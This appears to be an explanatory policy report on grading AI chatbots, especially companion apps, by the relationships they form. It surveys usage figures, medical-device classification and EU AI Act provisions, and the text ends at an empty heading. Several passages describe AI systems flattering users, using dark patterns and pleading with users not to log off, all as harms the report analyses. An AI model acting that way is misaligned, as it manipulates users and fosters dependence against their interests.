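# Grading AI risk by relational influence rather than task domain

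## What does it mean to grade AI by the relationship it forms?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into risk tiers, or risk classes, which determine how strict the duties on each system are. Most rulebooks base the tier on task domain, meaning the job a system does and the sector it does it in, such as hiring, diagnosis or border control. In the last few years, some researchers and policy writers have argued that the tier should also depend on whether a system forms an ongoing relationship with its user, and on how far that relationship changes what the user feels, believes and does.

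The proposal is mostly about companion chatbots, which companies design or market as friends, partners or confidants. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. But people also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the proposal is harder to limit to companion chatbots than it first looks.

### What a risk tier does

An AI system's risk tier determines whether the law restricts it. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems, puts mandatory requirements on others it labels high-risk, and leaves the rest largely alone. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the bottom tier as a residual category, containing every system that didn't meet the criteria for the upper tiers. So a product can be there because someone judged it harmless, or because nobody considered it when writing the criteria.

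The tier then determines the provider's duties. A provider in a strict tier may have to run impact assessments, arrange human oversight and report incidents, while one in a lenient tier may only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

The tier also determines who has the burden of proof, which is probably what matters most for AI companions. In a strict tier, the provider has to show that the product is acceptably safe before selling it. In a loose tier, the product goes on sale, and an injured user or a regulator has to show later that it caused harm. Harm is hard to prove with a faulty brake, and harder with a chatbot that someone talked to every night for a year, because proving it means reconstructing thousands of private messages and arguing about what the person would have done without them.

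### The two parts of relational influence

Relational influence is a system's power to affect a person's feelings, beliefs or choices through repeated, personal interaction. It covers two effects that are easily confused. In the first, the user forms a lasting bond with the system, seeks it out for comfort and feels distress at losing it. In the second, talking to the system changes what the user believes or decides to do.

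Persuasion and emotional attachment can each occur without the other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies them separately. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which people talked with language models about political issues and researchers measured how far their attitudes shifted. Their attitudes did shift, without anyone having to befriend the model. To study attachment, AISI tracked a Reddit community of Character.AI users during service outages. During one outage, the number of posts per hour rose to more than 30 times its usual level, and many posters described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are not typical users, but their distress does not depend on the app having changed their minds about anything.

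*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) offers a finer division, a taxonomy of relational risks applied to real conversations between people and companion chatbots. The study found that emotional dependence and deference to the AI's judgment were distinct mechanisms, alongside others such as exclusivity, social substitution and difficulty disengaging, so heavy reliance did not fall on a single scale from mild to intense attachment. It also distinguished reliance from observable harm, which was considerably less common and did not reliably accompany any single kind of reliance. A rule that set risk tiers by attachment alone would therefore catch many relationships that hurt nobody.

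### Four systems and how they go wrong

An image classifier for skin lesions is an example of a perceptual or analytic tool, which classifies, measures or scores something and passes the result to a person or a process. A doctor photographs a mole, and the software returns a probability that it is malignant. Its typical errors are false alarms and missed melanomas. A biopsy exposes a false alarm within days or weeks, while a missed cancer may take months or longer to show. Each error affects one output about one patient, and a developer can estimate how often errors happen before launch by running the software on images with a known diagnosis.

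A tool that scores job applications and produces a shortlist for a recruiter is the same kind of system. If it leaves out a good candidate, that person is harmed the same day but will seldom learn why. A bias against women or older people takes longer to detect because someone has to compare results across hundreds of applications, but the scores are on file for an auditor to check.

A general assistant that has a memory is harder to grade. The US Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) notes that such chatbots can recall earlier questions and tailor their replies, and that many do not avoid conversations that turn emotional or intimate. If the assistant gives a wrong date, a user who checks finds out in minutes. But suppose the user asks it every evening about a quarrel with a partner, and it always takes the user's side. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency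 to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. After three months the user may see the partner quite differently, even though each reply, taken alone, might pass any test of its content. In a survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 35% of people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

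The product of a companion app is the bond it forms with the user. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, define an AI companion as a social agent designed to pursue emotional bonds and long-term relationships. The harm might be that a user stops seeing friends, or wants to cut down and cannot. Such harm takes weeks or months to build up. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes an imbalance between users, who invest emotionally, and developers, who can alter or end the relationship through a product decision. An update may therefore undo overnight a bond that took a year to form.

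Companion apps can also do harm while working as their makers intend. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, counts 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular apps. Dark patterns are interface tricks that push users towards choices that serve the company, which here are probably staying longer, disclosing more and paying for features. Better engineering reduces malfunctions such as a missed melanoma, but it makes dark patterns more harmful because they get better at influencing users.

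*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) bases its criticism of the AI Act on this difference in timing. It argues that the drafters mainly had task-based systems in mind, whereas the harms of relational AI build up over weeks and months rather than coming from discrete decisions. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a table that sorts harms by type of system. The table ties relational and social harms strongly to chatbots that run on large language models and treats task-specific AI as largely insulated from them. It records the paper's judgement rather than a measurement, but the lesion classifier and the applicant ranker support it, since neither has an ongoing relationship with the patient or the candidate.

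However, gradual harm alone does not separate the two groups. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, cites a study of clinicians whose tumour detection rate was 6% lower after several months of performing colonoscopies with AI assistance. An analytic tool had apparently eroded their skill over time, without any single faulty output. If gradual harm were the whole case for a relational tier, the colonoscopy software would belong in it too.

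### How many people use companions

Industry figures are large but not very informative. The Congressional Research Service reports 220 million downloads of companion apps worldwide by July 2025, and more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI alone that year. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) puts visits to companion platforms at 1.1 to 2.2 billion a month, with an average session of 3.5 minutes. Downloads and visits don't show how many people use companion AI, since one person can account for dozens of either.

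Surveys should do better, but their estimates of AI companionship use among American adults alone range from 4% to 35%. Most of the spread probably comes from differences in what they asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of adults use chatbots "for companionship" and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. The latter figure is one in five among adults under 30 and about one in ten among those aged 30 to 49. These results come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people, which *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports in full. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) gives the 35% figure, which counts anyone who had ever tried a companion app. Only 8% called themselves frequent users.

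The figure from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University falls between the others, at 27% of adult internet users. Its definition is very broad, covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing or entertaining oneself. Only 8% of this group had used Character.AI, or about 2% of adult internet users.

British figures show the same gap between trying AI companions and using them regularly. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once, and 44% of those, or roughly 9% of the whole sample, did so at least weekly. That may be too high, because the respondents came from an online panel in which 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey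 that the same report cites. If companion use is inflated in the same proportion, which is only a guess, the weekly figure falls to between 5% and 6%. AISI asked 2,028 people about any use of AI for emotional purposes, including general assistants, and found that 33% had used it this way in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Regular companion use is therefore most likely in the single digits as a percentage of adults in both countries, which is still millions of people.

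Estimates for teenagers are further apart. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) also reports that half of teenagers use them regularly. A few months later, 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had casual conversations with chatbots, and 12% said that they got emotional support or advice from them. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Common Sense figures may include general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use as companions, which would explain part of the difference. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which includes younger children, uses a narrower measure. It found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or just under a third of all children in the survey, have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI.

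### From ELIZA to companion apps

The worry is much older than the apps. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to the Congressional Research Service, ELIZA recognised keywords and returned scripted responses, and it often became repetitive or incoherent when a user strayed from the script. Some people still confided in it, which troubled Weizenbaum. A lasting relationship with ELIZA was hardly possible, because it didn't remember previous conversations and no company was trying to keep people talking to it.

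Legal and policy writing followed the arrival of companion apps. In an early essay, *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari complained that discussion of AI focused on systems that escape human control and neglected systems that seduce people. They argued that relationships with nonhuman agents pose a different class of risks, and found lawmakers strikingly uninterested. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024) distinguished using AI for mundane tasks from using it to simulate personal relationships, and suggested extending the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover emotional manipulation. By May 2026 the European Parliament's research service had taken up the subject, with Negreiro and Anaç noting in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026) that the EU still had no legal framework specific to companions.

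### Three versions of the proposal

Proposals for making the law take relationships into account differ, and the most direct would give relational systems a class of their own. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recommends classifying AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential" as high-risk by adding them to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers would then have to assess safety before going to market. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of 248,830 Reddit posts about companions, would also grade systems within the class by their potential for emotional dependency, with stricter requirements for roles such as the romantic partner. This approach depends on the trigger, the fact that brings a system into the class. Replika would clearly qualify, and the lesion classifier clearly would not. Whether the assistant with a memory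 qualifies would depend on whether the law considers its declared purpose, its design or its actual use.

A second version keeps the task-based tiers and adds a separate grade for the relationship each system forms. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) supplies a scale that could serve for this second grade, running from Tier 0, plain tool use, to Tier 3, a deep relational bond. It assigns tiers by features. A system that combines persistent memory, emotional mirroring and a consistent persona is at least Tier 2, and one that adds explicit companion design, as Replika does, is Tier 3. The applicant ranker would score high for its task and zero for relationship, and the companion app would score roughly the reverse. The assistant would get a middling relational grade, which may be accurate, but somebody would still have to decide what duties that grade brings.

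The remaining version drops the relational class and imposes a general duty on every provider, whatever the tier. The reasoning for it appears in the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services. The report finds no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features such as sycophancy. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), a blog post from the Bennett School at Cambridge, would base the duty on the human role the AI takes on. A system that offers therapy would have to meet the rules for therapists, and one that interacts emotionally with children would owe them a caregiver's duty of care. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* proposes a more specific obligation for systems to which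 users have demonstrably become attached: to consult those users, give them notice and offer support before changing the features that matter to them.

A general duty avoids the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a companion, because the duty would apply either way. But unless lawmakers also require a check before launch, the provider does not have to prove anything beforehand, and the burden of proof falls back on the user, who has a year of messages to explain.

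## How do medical device rules grade software, and where do they put a chatbot that acts as a friend?

Medical device law already makes some software companies prove a product is safe before selling it, which is what many critics want for companion apps. It also grades software partly by influence, though in a narrower sense than relational influence. But these rules cover a product only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and a company that sells a chatbot as a friend can usually avoid stating one.

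### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed a common scheme for medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The scheme assigns each product to one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in a healthcare decision.

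| Patient's condition | Inform clinical management | Drive clinical management | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

The columns differ mainly in what follows the software's output. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management helps guide the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of disease. Software that informs clinical management sets out options or collects data without triggering near-term action.

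A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health. Software for fragile patients, such as children, also belongs in the critical category. A serious condition is often curable and normally leaves the user time to notice a wrong recommendation. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

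IMDRF's skin cancer examples show how the columns work. Software that analyses a lesion and identifies it as malignant or benign is in Category IV. Software that takes pictures and tracks growth, to supplement the other information a doctor uses, is in Category III. The disease is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference comes from how much the diagnosis relies on the software.

The type of user can also move a product up a row. If lay people use software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical. This would matter a lot for a therapy chatbot.

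The grid has no legal force. IMDRF offered it as a shared vocabulary that does not replace national classifications. A follow-up, IMDRF (2025), adds guidance on describing a product's features and linking them to risks.

### Classes in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, which its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains in the context of mental health products. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. Their makers must follow general controls, such as registering the device and reporting problems, but can generally skip review before sale. Class II adds special controls, which may include clinical data, software requirements and specific labelling. A Class II maker typically files a 510(k) to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.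 If no comparable product exists, the maker can submit a De Novo request to create a new device type. Class III is for high-risk devices. Their makers generally need premarket approval, which requires them to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation first classifies software by the decision it supports. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I,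 where makers mostly certify their own products. An independent body must check products in class IIa and above, and that requirement can also make an AI system high-risk under the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation to relax Rule 11 and leave more low-risk software in class I.

### Influence on a decision

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) clearly define influence in schemes of this kind. They adapt an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices to grade risk by "system influence" and "decision consequence". System influence is the weight a system's output carries compared with other evidence, such as clinical studies or expert judgment. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision, which depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could detect the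 error in time.

Influence and consequence are each rated from low to high. A bank's loan model is high on both, so its overall risk is high. A model that predicts which students will drop out has high influence but medium consequence, so its overall risk is medium-high. Software that schedules hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so its overall risk is low-medium.

A companion app is hard to place on this scale. If a user asks it whether to leave a partner, an assessor could grade that exchange and would rate the app's influence as high if the user consulted nobody else. But someone who talks to the app every night for a year and gradually stops calling friends may never ask it to help with a decision. In that case there is no specific question to assess, and Kandikatla and Radeljić treat risk as arising when people use a system to address one.

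IMDRF's list of factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients includes how much the user depends on the software's output. However, it based its categories on two broad factors that a maker can describe in a statement of intended use. IMDRF also noted that existing rules, written largely for software inside hardware devices, take account of duration of use. Its grid leaves duration out, so software used once and software used daily for a year fall into the same category if their purpose is the same.

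The FDA's newer discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), goes a little further towards covering conversation. It sets out another grid, on which the FDA is seeking feedback. One axis runs from giving information, through directing action, to taking action, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The other axis is the harm that could follow if a user relies on an incorrect output. The FDA suggests that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if the software never uses a word like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the advice less directive.

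The FDA also asks how to grade conversations that shift over many turns towards recommendations or instructions. An answer could cover a chatbot that moves from sympathy to advice about medication, but it would probably miss emotional dependence, because the grid's other axis measures only the harm from incorrect outputs. The FDA's paper is not guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't explain which functions count as devices, or how its grid relates to Classes I to III.

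### Where US device law stops

For mental health apps, the more important boundary is the one between regulated devices and everything else. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by an FDA official, divides software into three steps of increasing risk:

- **Not a device.** An app sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and encourage a positive outlook.
- **A device that the FDA leaves alone.** An app offers patients with diagnosed anxiety a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements that may apply.
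- **A device that the FDA regulates.** An app provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. This type has its own entry in the federal rules, 21 CFR 882.5801.

The motivational app doesn't mention illness, the coping app supports people who have an illness, and the therapy app treats the illness. A chatbot could have much the same conversation with a user at any of these three levels.

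At the lowest step, US statute excludes software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to disease. The FDA also has a policy, updated in January 2026, for products that pose little risk and make only general wellness claims. Those claims can cover relaxation, stress management and self-esteem, and some may mention a chronic condition if a healthy lifestyle is well known to help with it. The policy's examples of products that are too risky are mainly physical, such as implants and lasers, and the January changes mostly concerned wearable sensors.

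The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in the same month. The KevinMD opinion piece *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) criticizes the guidance for largely failing to address symptom checkers and health chatbots for consumers.

Even when software counts as a medical device, the FDA concentrates on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended. This makes sense for a lesion classifier, but it misses the harm a companion app can do while working as intended.

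### The committee and the depression chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's briefing described an imaginary patient with major depressive disorder who is often tearful and has refused therapy but is willing to try software. The software is a prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, that mimics a conversation with a human therapist. It treats adults aged 22 and over who aren't currently in therapy, and the patient uses it alone at home.

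The FDA then changed the product in three steps. First, the maker sells it over the counter to people diagnosed with depression. Next, the chatbot diagnoses and treats depression by itself. Finally, it covers several conditions related to sadness, and its user may have no diagnosis and may just have been feeling sad. That user is hard to distinguish from someone who downloads a companion app after a bad month. The FDA also asked whether the committee's answers would change for children and adolescents.

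According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, committee members hesitated to recommend the prescription version for higher-risk patients, including children, adolescents and people at risk of severe depression or suicide, unless a clinician oversaw its use. The over-the-counter version also worried them. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) adds that the committee started from an estimate of risk for the intended use, and that experts wanted makers to monitor performance continuously.

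The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to devices with a medical purpose and set aside broadly available AI tools, which excluded companion chatbots. Members of the public raised the subject anyway. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate companions as medical devices, saying that many young people with chronic conditions use them as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research centre NCHR, argued that the line between wellness and mental health products is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

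Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI took the opposite view. His company makes Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He argued that wellness products like Ash can remain low-risk under existing guidance. When a committee member asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app cannot diagnose and that users must pair it with professional care. These notices do little to address Zuckerman's objection, because a user's condition can change after they read them.

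### No authorised generative therapist so far

By late September 2026, the FDA had still not authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app vendor's website, Moen (2026) found none among the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Moen is less reliable on the FDA's other activity. He writes that nothing public followed the committee meeting, but by then the agency had released its discussion paper and admitted an AI therapy service to a pilot.

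Other products have come close. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that patients use it alongside care from a clinician, and Moen notes that it is not conversational AI. The FDA has also cleared a language model that talks to patients, but for diabetes. Steptoe (2026) explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that the UpDoc app uses the model for conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan the patient's doctor has set.

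The nearest thing to an approved AI therapist is Unpacked, made by the London company Limbic. According to MedTech Dive, its AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety or depression by telephone, and a clinician oversees the service. Unpacked has no marketing authorisation, but it reaches patients through the programme described in the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The FDA can decide not to enforce premarket requirements for participants while they collect data from real use, and it expects them to apply for authorisation later. Participants can offer a device this way only within a Medicare payment scheme and alongside supervised treatment.

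Limbic also excludes many of the people whom such a product could hurt most. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia and eating disorders among the exclusions. Innolitics would place Unpacked in the "limited" consequences column of the FDA's August grid, and thinks it might move to "moderate" without those exclusions. Device law does not require companion apps to exclude the same people.

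### Three products under the same rules

Of the systems described earlier, the skin-lesion classifier is the easiest to grade. Its maker intends it to detect cancer, so it is a medical device in both the US and Europe. IMDRF would put it in Category IV if it makes the diagnosis and in Category III if it only supplements a doctor's information. Under Rule 11 it could reach class III, because a missed melanoma can kill. The company could call the product a mole diary, but that would be true only if it removed the malignancy score, which is what customers are paying for.

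A therapy chatbot for depression belongs in the "treat or diagnose" column. It would be in Category III if depression counts as a serious condition and a clinician supports the patient. The same chatbot sold directly to the public would be in Category IV because of the provision on lay users. In the United States it would be a device, and its maker would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval because the FDA has not authorised any generative product of this type. In Europe it would be in at least class IIa if its output informs decisions about therapy.

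A company could take the same language model, give it a name, a warm voice and a long memory, and sell it as a companion. If the company promises that the app will relieve depression, the app is a medical device and gets the same category as the therapy chatbot. If the company promises instead that it "helps you unwind after a stressful day", the app can claim to be a wellness product. If the company promises only "a friend who is always there", there is no health claim to assess, and the app falls outside the grid. The code is the same in each case, and a depressed user may have the same conversation with it.

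In the United States, a company cannot always avoid device law by making no medical claims. The FDA can also infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. An app that led users through a structured course of treatment for panic disorder could therefore be a device whatever its advertisements promised. In the EU, the definition depends more heavily on what the maker states in labels, instructions, sales material and its clinical evaluation. Even where design counts as evidence, a persistent memory and an affectionate persona suggest that the company wants users to form a bond, which is not a medical purpose, so a maker can stay outside device law more easily the more purely relational its app is.

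### The dispute over intended use

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that this way of classifying software does not suit open-ended conversation. The research institute found that language models regularly function as mental health tools however developers label them, and that users come to depend on them in ways unlike those seen with traditional digital health products. It also accuses many developers of deliberately choosing words such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules. In its view, a chatbot that looks and acts like therapy is in a grey zone where the wellness label no longer matches the risk.

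The scale of use supports part of this. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. With no authorised generative product available, almost all of them must have used something the FDA had never reviewed for that purpose. Data & Society's argument is strongest for chatbots that imitate a clinician, and for those the FDA's power to look at design may already be enough if the agency chooses to use it. The argument is weaker for a companion app that offers only company, which may create dependence without resembling therapy.

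The FDA has shown some willingness to judge devices by more than their labels. The law firm Crowell, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, reads the August discussion paper as a sign that the agency will characterise devices by substance and context. That approach would help regulators grade a chatbot that already counts as a device, but it would not by itself bring a companion app under the rules.

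One reason for regulators to keep judging products by intended use is legal. Congress defined a device largely by what its maker intends it to do, so the FDA cannot simply replace that test with evidence of how people use a product. If it could, ChatGPT, a search engine or a diary might become a medical device because some of its users are depressed.

The other reason, apparent from the FDA's briefing for the committee, is practical. To judge whether a product works, the agency needs to know which condition it treats and in whom. This determines who can join a trial, how long it should last and what counts as improvement. For a depression chatbot, researchers can recruit people with depression and measure their symptoms. A companion that promises friendship has no obvious patient group or symptom score, so a regulator would have to decide what it is supposed to improve before testing it.

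## Where does the EU AI Act place a companion chatbot?

The EU's AI Act, like medical device law, sorts most products by what their makers intend them to do. The Act does not list companionship among those purposes, so a companion chatbot that works only through text usually falls in a tier where the main duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A tool that ranks job applicants has no relationship with anybody, but it falls one tier higher and carries much heavier duties.

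The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. A system can be high-risk either as a regulated product or because its use appears in Annex III. Article 50 sets the disclosure duties. The simplest way to place a companion app is to check it against these provisions in order, starting with the top tier.

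### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative AI. To use it against a companion app, a regulator would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
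3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with its user whenever she tries to log off, and she stays up another hour. The pleading may well be a manipulative technique, and she would not otherwise have decided to stay. But one lost hour of sleep is not significant harm. A year of lost sleep that led to her losing her job might be, but the regulator would then have to link the job loss to the pleading.

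Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whatever technique the AI uses, and the regulator doesn't have to identify an uninformed decision, so it is easier to use on behalf of a 14-year-old. But the list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness or grief. The ban would probably not protect a well-paid widower who came to depend on a companion chatbot, although a lawyer might argue that isolation is a social situation.

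Neither ban depends on the provider's declared purpose. According to an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Article 5(1)(b) can therefore reach general assistants as well as products marketed as therapy. The explainer cites an example from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, in which a therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Under the same guidelines, providers are responsible for keeping a system off the market if it is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

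### Do the bans ask for too much proof?

The legal scholar Joshua Krook has criticised the ban on manipulation for requiring too much proof of purpose and harm. The text only partly supports his point about purpose. The distortion can be an "effect", so a regulator need not show that the company wanted it. But "purposefully" still qualifies the manipulative technique in Article 5(1)(a), which could matter a lot for language models. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) points out that a chatbot may become manipulative without anyone designing it to. Developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to reward replies that reassure them. A company could then argue that it had no manipulative purpose. That would be hard to sustain if its staff had written the pleading messages themselves, and it would not help under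 Article 5(1)(b), which has no equivalent condition.

Krook's argument about harm is stronger. The harm only has to be reasonably likely, but it must be significant and result from the distorted behaviour. In its discussion of AI-assisted scams, the Commission wants a plausible causal link between the system and the financial loss. A companion chatbot leaves only private messages as evidence, without the bank transfer that usually documents a scam.

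Like *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Teo and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to harms that build up over time, because the law works best for a single event with a traceable cause. But they concede that the Act allows accumulated harm to count as significant, and that the Commission's guidelines leave this to a case-by-case assessment.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision, and someone who sees her friends a little less each month may never have made one. Teo and colleagues similarly call the provision's framing transactional. Under Article 5(1)(b), distorted behaviour is enough, and withdrawing from friends is behaviour, so their criticism applies much more strongly to Article 5(1)(a).

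The Act's second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they are due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Teo and colleagues call weaknesses that arise during the relationship itself "emergent vulnerabilities". For example, a man might be secure when he installs the app and unable to do without it a year later. The ban would not normally cover this dependence, even though the app created it.

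There is a good reason not to lower the threshold for a ban. Teo and colleagues note that users' experiences range from chatbots' alleged involvement in deaths to better mental health, and they doubt that such varied experiences can justify an outright ban. A ban takes the product away from everyone, including those it helps, so a demanding standard of proof is easier to defend for a ban than for a tier that only requires safety checks.

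### High risk as a regulated product

A companion app that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be high-risk under Article 6. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and if those laws require an independent check. The relevant law for a companion app is the Medical Device Regulation, whose Rule 11 can put therapy software in a class that needs such a check.

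A chatbot's medical purpose doesn't have to be its only purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An app whose provider sells it both as a friend and as a treatment for depression could therefore be high-risk. The provider would need a risk management system, rules for handling data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, and would have to show that the app is accurate and robust. An app offered only for friendship or general well-being is not high-risk on this basis.

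### High risk by sector

The other route is Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only specific use cases within each of these areas are high-risk. Those under employment include recruitment and selection, so the applicant-ranking tool is high-risk once its provider offers it for that purpose.

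A recruiter's involvement does not change this. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, the European Commission explains that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not exempt them from the tier. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that improve something a person has already finished. But a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and a tool that scores candidates on their personal histories almost certainly profiles them.

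The Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for companion apps. The Commission writes in the draft that language-based AI social companions are "not specifically classified as high-risk". A provider can therefore offer an app that talks to a teenager every night for a year without doing the risk assessment that the Act requires for CV-sorting software.

Point 8(b), the one entry in Annex III about changing people's minds, covers systems whose providers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that political actors use to simulate a dialogue with voters and win them over to a candidate. Such a chatbot is high-risk even if it persuades nobody, because the Commission considers its actual results immaterial. A trusted companion that shifts its user's politics without being intended to is not high-risk under this point.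 Point 8(b) comes closer than any other entry to grading a system by its influence on beliefs, but it still depends on the system's declared purpose.

Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising implied otherwise. A general assistant could therefore become high-risk because employers might use it to rank job applicants. Millions of people confiding in it would not make it high-risk, because confiding is not a listed use. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

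### Why the emotion-recognition entry may miss a text-only companion

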